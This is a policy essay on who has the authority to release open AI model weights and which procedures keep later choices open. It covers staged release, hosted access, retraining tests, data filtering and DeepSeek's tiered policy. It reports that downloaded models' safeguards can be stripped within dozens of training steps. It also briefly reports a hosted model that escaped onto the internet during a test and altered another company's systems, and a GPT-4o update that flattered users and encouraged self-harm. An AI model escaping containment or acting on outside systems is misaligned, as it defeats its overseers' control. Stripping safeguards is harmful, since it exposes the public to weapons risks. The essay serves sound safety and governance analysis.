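Better estimates don't give anyone the right to decide. A developer that paid to train a model can usually do what it likes with the weights, but ownership is a better basis for claiming a right to withhold them than a right to release them. Owners don't normally have to hand over their property, and they rarely have a right to endanger others with it. The owner of a reservoir, for example, may not open the gates on the village below. Ownership becomes a weaker reason for withholding as time passes. Patents and copyrights expire,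 and the common law has long limited how far into the future the dead can control their property.

In the United States, a developer might instead appeal to the First Amendment's protection of speech. The closest precedent is about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an algorithm called Snuffle, but the State Department refused him permission under its export rules. According to an article on the legal website Lawfare, a district court ruled that both his academic paper and his source code were speech.

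It is uncertain whether this extends to weights. Programmers write source code in a language other people can read, but even a model's developers can't read its weights that way. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are nonetheless "models of expressive activity" and have a good claim to the strictest constitutional protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that some laws about weights might be unconstitutional but that safety laws in general are not. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered the question still open in late October. He recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way.

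This dispute will affect what the American government may forbid, but it can't establish that a developer is entitled to choose for everyone else, because people can have a legal right to say something they ought to keep to themselves. The right also usually covers silence, so it would protect a company that refuses to publish as much as one that publishes. And it limits only American authorities, so a court in Brazil could treat the same weights as a dangerous product.

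### Voters and everyone affected

An elected government has a better claim than a company. Voters can remove it, it can hear from people who have no stake in the company, and its decision applies to every developer on its territory, which ends the unilateralist's curse among them. But Bostrom and his co-authors point out that deferring to national laws recreates the problem between countries, because the government with the most favourable view of the initiative is the most likely to allow it. If ten governments each have an independent 0.1 chance of wrongly permitting a release, the chance that at least one does so is again about 0.65.

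A democratic mandate is also limited in time. People live under many laws they never voted for, and this is tolerable partly because a later parliament can repeal those laws, but no parliament can undo the publication of a model's weights.

People who publish secrets sometimes claim to be acting for democracy. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, although the four governments thought to know the mechanism had each kept it secret. The staff believed that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They had a point, since voters can't decide about something they don't know exists. But voters hadn't authorized the magazine to make the choice either, and once the article was published, they could no longer decide whether it should be.

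Both the governments and the magazine left out most of the people who would bear the consequences. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular as a rule for choosing voters, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. He argued for including everyone whom any of the available options might affect, which for many decisions is nearly everybody in the world.

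Bostrom and his co-authors face the same question in deciding who should take part in their majority vote. Suppose two of the three actors able to launch a project favour it, but millions of people it would affect oppose it. A vote among only the three looks unfair. It would also be biased, because anyone who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. For example, an AI company that refused on principle to train a model on virology would be excluded from a vote among the companies that had trained one. But it also seems unfair to include an actor that intends to ignore the result. Bostrom and his co-authors leave the question open, though they note that the actors able to launch the project are at least easy to identify.

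An irreversible release could also affect people not yet born, so the principle does not work as a voting rule. At about 130 million births a year, 13 billion people will be born in the next century, compared with the 8 billion alive now. If representatives cast one vote for each of those future people, they could outvote the living on everything. The principle is more useful as a guide to whose interests a decision-maker has to consider.

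### Consent by proxy

Consent can justify a risk that nothing else would, as when a patient agrees to dangerous surgery. People who download a model may accept its licence, but those who would die in an epidemic it helped cause have agreed to nothing. A developer could ask some living people for consent, but not the unborn, because consent requires someone who exists, understands the proposal and is free to refuse it. Later approval is no substitute, because even if a woman born in 2080 is glad the model was released, she never had a chance to refuse.

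People often consent on behalf of those who can't, such as young children and unconscious patients. They may try to work out what the person would have wanted, or act in her best interests. Relatives of an unconscious woman can report what she used to say about life support, but people not yet born have no opinions to report. A proxy for them has to rely on their interests, which are clear enough where nearly everyone's are the same. The proxy could confidently refuse an epidemic for them, but couldn't say whether they would rather be anonymous in a crowd or able to identify strangers.

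The law often limits what proxies may do when a decision is irreversible. In many countries, a guardian needs a court's approval to consent to the sterilisation of someone who cannot decide for herself. This suggests that nobody should agree to an irreversible release of AI capabilities on behalf of later generations without independent scrutiny. But a proxy can also do permanent harm by refusing, and courts overrule parents who refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs to survive.

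A country can appoint an official to represent future generations instead of relying on individual proxies. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can advise public bodies and make recommendations but can't veto their decisions. Israel's parliament set up a similar commission in 2001 and let it lapse after five years. Such an office could make a developer explain in public what its model might do over several decades. But the current generation can abolish the office when it becomes inconvenient, as Israel's experience shows.

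The powers of such an office would also matter. If it could only object to releases, it would tend to block too many. If several offices each had a veto, the unilateralist's curse would apply in reverse, since one office's mistaken objection could block a release that should go ahead. A representative of future people should also be able to ask a company why it is keeping a medical model to itself, who can use it in the meantime, and when the restriction will end.

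The people affected by withholding a technology haven't consented to it either. The women whom the Chamberlens could have helped never agreed to let the family keep its obstetric forceps secret, and people in 2080 haven't agreed to let one company have exclusive use of a capability for the preceding fifty years. If a decision required the consent of everyone it affects, neither releasing a model nor withholding it would be permissible, so the lack of consent can't be a reason to prefer one to the other.

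### Who decides in late 2026

In most cases the owner of a model's weights decides whether to publish them. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and Amazon published Ergo in December. The companies that signed the July letter on open weights disagreed with Amodei about what the rules should be, but meanwhile each could decide for its own models.

The Trump administration runs a voluntary safety review for advanced models and has said little about it in public. In an opinion piece published on 13 August, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote that the review "apparently excludes" open-weight models, both American and Chinese. He attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He also calls the review voluntary in name only, because the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export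 controls. The administration may have changed the review's scope since then.

If MacCarthy is right about the exclusion, a company can avoid the scrutiny it would otherwise face by giving up the power to switch its model off, even though permanence is a reason for more scrutiny. He mentions Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. At the time, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy wants Congress to require testing of both open and closed models.

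China's government is moving towards formal permission. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights of any model that

- took at least 10^26 operations to train,
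- has at least two trillion parameters, or
- ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

The draft would ban exports of some AI technology for writing malicious code. A separate part would ban exports of techniques for modifying dangerous microbes to give them new abilities. The public could comment until 15 November, and five days later Akin still described the list as a proposal. One part already has legal force, requiring companies since 16 October to register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies.

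The draft is less restrictive for open-weight models than this suggests. It exempts technology already in the public domain, and developers that want to publish could get automatic licences. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, says they will get "immediate approval upon filing". Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases, according to a state-linked outlet cited in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026).

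The Chinese government could already have stopped such releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, inferred in August that officials hadn't considered the risks of Kimi K3 and its predecessors unacceptable. Under the draft, officials would grant permission case by case instead of simply tolerating releases. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the automatic licences will be extra paperwork or a new means of control, which won't be clear until officials refuse one.

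ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) observes that the exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to rush out their largest models before the rule becomes final. The exemption is sensible, because a ministry gains little by restricting the export of a file that is already all over the world, but it means that whoever publishes a model first has decided that its export won't be restricted.

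Alibaba, by contrast, kept the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that this was a change from earlier Qwen flagships and that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which puts it above the draft's threshold. The model became generally available on 16 November after a preview that began on the 11th (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026). Alibaba promised to release smaller versions of the series.

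Ding and Anderson don't report why Alibaba withheld Qwen's weights, and the government may not have been the cause. They do report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all reduced their latest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks after the draft appeared, but Alibaba may have withheld the weights because it wanted to charge for its best model, as OpenAI does. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro under the same registration rule, so the draft can't have made open release impossible.

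In both countries, the decision belongs to the owner, officials or both. Neither foreigners who would face the consequences nor anyone speaking for later generations has a formal part in it.

### Deciding alone and deciding for good

Many of these defects also apply to a decision to withhold a model. A company that withholds one may profit from its choice as much as a company that releases one, has no mandate from people abroad, and can't consult people who haven't been born. Sharing evidence, letting outsiders vote, or appointing a representative for future people would improve either decision.

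When ten developers have the same AI capability, any one of them can release it even if the other nine refuse, so withholding it requires all ten to agree. If only one company has the capability and nobody else can reproduce it, its refusal is as decisive as its release would be, and its critics can fairly demand the same justification for both.

Withholding a model also has a defect: the holder continues to decide who may use it, often in secret, so the people who lose out may not know there is anything to challenge. But other people can correct this later. A legislature could require a company to submit to outside review, give hospitals access or publish the model by a certain date.

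No legislature can repeal the release of a model's weights. Even if every living adult voted for the release, giving it as much authority as living people can confer, those who later wanted to withdraw that permission would have no way to do so. Anyone who wants to check a developer's authority to publish has to do it before the weights are released.

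## Release procedures that leave later choices open

Before a developer uploads a model's weights, it can publish a smaller version, let outsiders use the full one on its own servers, or test how capable the model becomes when trained for harmful tasks. It can also leave some subjects out of the training data, announce in advance what would stop a release, or promise to release the weights after a few years. Each option has drawbacks, and they differ in how much they leave for other people to decide later.

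### Publishing in stages

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model that it announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it began with the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. It published a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. At each stage OpenAI could have kept the remaining versions private, though it couldn't take back the ones it had already published.

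Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, and by November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The comparison of credibility was useful, but it didn't depend on staging, because OpenAI gave its research partners the full model before publishing it and could have done so without releasing anything. During the several months that staging added, nobody seemed to do much harm with the smaller versions. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with downloaded copies, and anyone planning a propaganda campaign may have been waiting for a better model.

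In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University trained their own version of the full GPT-2 model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and published it. For the last two and a half months before releasing the model itself, OpenAI was withholding something people could already get elsewhere. The main drawback of the procedure was that most researchers had to wait nine months for the best version.

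Developers still publish small models before large ones, though often for commercial reasons. In early December 2026, Alibaba, which had kept Qwen4-Max closed, released the weights of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen4 model. To outsiders, this looks the same as a staged release that has stopped halfway.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, see staged release as a way for developers to watch for unexpected uses, study possible harms and change their plans before a model is fully open. Releasing a small model first is poorly suited to this if the dangerous abilities appear only in the large one. If people can't get a model with 35 billion parameters to break into a browser, that gives little assurance that they couldn't do it with one that has 2.4 trillion.

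### Access before the weights

A developer learns more when outsiders use the full model on its servers, because it can see what they do, and it can still change the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released four months later. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

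Some companies let customers retrain a hosted model. A developer that plans to publish the weights after a trial of this kind has an unusual reason to permit harmful retraining during it, since the developer wants to see what people will do once nobody can stop them. This seems reasonable only with vetted testers, because otherwise the trial could cause the harm it is meant to predict. The trial can also miss criminals if the developer has announced a release date, because they can avoid being watched by waiting for it.

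The trial also needs to be long enough. Moonshot gave itself at most eleven days to learn from Kimi K3's users before it was due to release the weights. Eleven days might be enough to expose an obvious fault, but a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues takes much longer.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes two forms of restricted access for researchers. One lets them download the model after the developer has checked their credentials, an approach based on medical databases such as UK Biobank. The other is a sandbox, where researchers experiment with the model without receiving the raw weights.

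A vetted download may turn into a full release that nobody chose. Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers and lost control of it in about a week. By contrast, a developer can close a sandbox at any time. A sandbox could also meet many scientific needs if the developer let researchers inspect the model's internal calculations, but they would depend on the developer's permission and on the sandbox staying open. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that either arrangement needs continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure.

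Engineers have also looked for ways to release only part of a model. In a split deployment, some of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. This is slower because the two parts must exchange data for each piece of text, and attackers can easily reconstruct the server's part if both it and the model are small. Another method encrypts the whole model so that it works only with inputs the developer has prepared. Current versions can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, according to Casper and colleagues, so Kimi K3 is more than 28,000 times too large.

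Under hosted access, only the company running the servers can later choose whether to publish the weights. If the trial goes well, the company may find it earns more by never publishing them. Outsiders who were promised an open model would then need some way to hold the company to its promise.

### Testing gpt-oss without its safeguards

People who download a model can remove its safeguards, so testing the model as released may reveal little about what they will be able to do with it. The developer can instead retrain the model for harmful tasks and measure how well it performs them before deciding whether to publish it.

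Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, after a delay that it attributed to safety concerns, OpenAI tried to make the larger version as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Its researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, let it browse the web for them, and trained it on hacking competitions. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for publishing the weights.

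Every choice stayed open during the test because no outsider had the model. The test required computing power and specialists who knew how to make a model dangerous, and OpenAI had to keep the retrained version secure. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it for harm before release. Smaller companies may lack the staff for this, and companies of any size may prefer not to find out how dangerous their models could become.

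A reassuring result shows only that these testers did not make the model dangerous with the methods they tried. Casper and colleagues note that such tests are sensitive to technical settings, that researchers have mostly studied retraining rather than other ways of altering a model, and that no standard procedure exists. Methods also improve while the released weights stay the same. People in 2028 may get more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI could in 2025, so a developer should leave a margin for progress it can't yet measure.

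The comparison with o3 is also limited. It showed that gpt-oss was less capable than a model OpenAI had judged acceptable as a hosted product. But OpenAI could have added new filters to o3 or withdrawn it if that judgment had proved wrong.

### Leaving knowledge out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing documents on the subject before training, in the hope that the model will have little knowledge of it even after strangers have altered the weights. Greenblatt guessed how far filtering out virology would cut the risk from biological weapons. Researchers have since measured only how much filtering reduces models' knowledge and how much of that reduction remains after further training.

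The best published result comes from a team led by Kyle O'Brien, who also co-wrote the review by Casper and colleagues. In 2025 the team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. The models knew much less about biological threats, and the effect largely withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. When outside researchers tested safeguards added after training, they usually undid them within dozens of steps, and the best safeguards lasted only several hundred. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, and the team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

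These results do not yet show that filtering would protect a leading model. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering. OpenAI's researchers tried a form of filtering with gpt-oss and found it ineffective. The two teams' results may differ because they filtered differently, but developers seldom publish enough detail to check. Casper and colleagues also doubt that thousands of training steps are a serious obstacle, since the computing power needed is cheap.

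Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field. It has worked less well for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crime. Cybersecurity is a hard case because the knowledge needed to attack a system is closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend it.

O'Brien's filtering method took little compute partly because it removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, so the resulting model would be less useful to students and vaccine researchers. The developer could host a second, unfiltered model for them. If people later decided that the subject was safe to share, somebody could add it to the open model, so leaving knowledge out is easier to reverse than putting it in.

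The decision has to come early, however. If a developer discovers only at the end of a long training run that its filter missed too much, it must retrain the model or release it with the flaw.

### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

Before it has a finished model and a launch date, a developer can also decide which results would stop a release. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy of this kind, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down an AI system. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company places each model in one of three tiers for each risk by comparing it with existing models.

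| Tier | Ability in the risk area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | After passing the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading reference models | After further analysis, strict safety measures, tests without external safeguards and approval by an internal committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
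| L3 | At or above the leading reference models | Only if analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's red line, and the company records it internally |

DeepSeek's policy bars it from publishing an L3 model if it can't document a safety margin, or any model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek may then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. 程 (2026) reports the L2 requirements in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* and adds that DeepSeek should prefer safety measures that keep working after release.

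Because the tiers depend on other companies' models, one company's release can change the tier of another company's model. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of cyberattacks and the best hosted models score 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival publishes an open-weight model the following week that scores 70, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, although it is as dangerous as before.

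This builds the defence that "it was coming anyway" into the rule. The defence is fairly good here because the rival's model is already out, so DeepSeek doesn't have to predict it. But if every company followed the same rule, each L2 release would raise the level that the next company could reach without special scrutiny. DeepSeek plans to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of its releases to each risk, which might reveal this gradual rise.

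The strictest tier may rarely apply. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. This estimate is for general ability, and a model could be closer to the lead in one of the four risk areas. Still, DeepSeek's best models seem much more likely to fall in L2, where the outcome depends on the committee's judgment.

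Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek's committee will have at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. 程 wonders how anyone will quantify the safety margin. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's earlier record gives this doubt some support, since the company was one of three with failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

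DeepSeek has made some outside checking possible. It promises that each release will come with a model card summarising the test results, including external ones, and explaining the decision. It also commissioned the Chinese organisation Concordia AI to evaluate a version of V4 Pro, and the results came out on 25 November. But if DeepSeek publishes an L3 model, outsiders will have to trust an internal record of the safety margin unless the model card covers the margin.

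The tests without external safeguards may also be weaker than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Removing the filters around a model shows how it behaves when somebody runs it at home, but not what it could do after someone retrained it to cause harm.

Özcan and colleagues' scheme differs mainly in who sets the limits and what happens to models that exceed them. They want government AI safety institutes to lead work on the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, so that companies share a standard. Most models would remain free to download. A model above the threshold with clear scientific benefits could be released to vetted researchers or in a sandbox, and some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

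Without a shared standard, companies can make different decisions about what is safe to release. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 closed and warned that it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. Those tests don't measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so the higher scores don't prove that R1 was unsafe to release. But the example does suggest that one company's limit achieves little if its competitors use a different one.

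A common threshold that didn't change with the market would avoid the drift in DeepSeek's tiers. But it would keep restricting a model after equally capable ones were freely available, when the restriction protected hardly anyone, so the institutes would need a procedure for relaxing it. Their mandates also differ between countries, so agreement could take longer than several generations of models.

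### Opening older models on a schedule

A company normally keeps a model closed until it sees a reason to publish it, and its successors may never look for one. If a schedule requires the company to open each model by a certain date, it needs a reason to keep a model closed.

The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that, in exchange, they publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators have approved them. Even older models now stay closed, partly because the companies fear distillation, and people who build products can't plan around occasional releases.

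The institute admits that few models would be suitable, since they must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to their owners' intellectual property. The timing of release makes these conditions hard to meet. Open-weight models follow the best hosted ones so closely that a three-year-old model would have little to offer a new business or most criminals. A three-month-old model might be valuable to both.

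An old model would still be useful to historians and to scientists who want to repeat an experiment. If companies had to release models openly when they retired them, research on those models could still be repeated, and the public would not have to rely on a company's promise to preserve the file.

The schedule must leave room to refuse a release. By the time a model is due to open, people may have used it on the company's servers for years and know far more about its dangers than anyone did at launch. An evaluation at that point would be better informed than any test before launch, but it is of little use if the model must be released whatever the evaluators find. Congress could withdraw the antitrust protection from a company that invented excuses for delay, but it would have no comparable remedy if evaluators wrongly approved a model.

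### If a rival releases first

| Procedure | Can the developer stop halfway? | Does it produce information? | Does it still work if a rival releases first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Yes, but earlier stages stay public | Some, mainly about smaller models | Hardly; people can use the rival's full model |
| Hosted or vetted access | Yes, if the weights stay on its servers | Yes, and the developer can watch the use | It still informs, but protects less |
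| Testing without safeguards | Yes | Yes, about what the testers could achieve | Yes, though the added risk from release may be smaller |
| Leaving knowledge out | It can add the knowledge later, but not remove it from released copies | Little without further tests | Not if the rival's model has the knowledge |
| Conditions announced in advance | Yes, until publication | Only if they require tests | DeepSeek's become looser; fixed ones hold but protect less |
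| Scheduled opening | Yes, if evaluators can refuse | Yes, from years of hosted use | Yes for research, less so for competition |

After a rival's release, procedures that produce information remain more useful than those that work by keeping a capability scarce. If Moonshot publishes a dangerous model tomorrow, a company that has spent a month testing a similar one can still tell hospitals and software maintainers what to expect.

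The rival may also take none of these precautions. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, which was for a time among the strongest open-weight models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Open models now lag by four months on average, so if a developer took that long to release its best model today, an open equivalent could be available for the last five months of the process.

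A developer can shorten the process by testing the model without safeguards while vetted users try it on the developer's servers, since neither step requires sharing the weights with outsiders. Filtering adds little time if the developer plans it before training. Publishing smaller versions first takes longer because people need time to use each one, and it is useful mainly when the developer can learn something from them that it can't learn from hosted use.

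Companies could also agree to wait for one another's tests before releasing models. In the United States, such an agreement might break antitrust law, because competitors who jointly delay products can look like a cartel. The antitrust protection that the laboratories want from Congress might allow it, depending on how Congress defined safety cooperation. Even then, the agreement wouldn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai.
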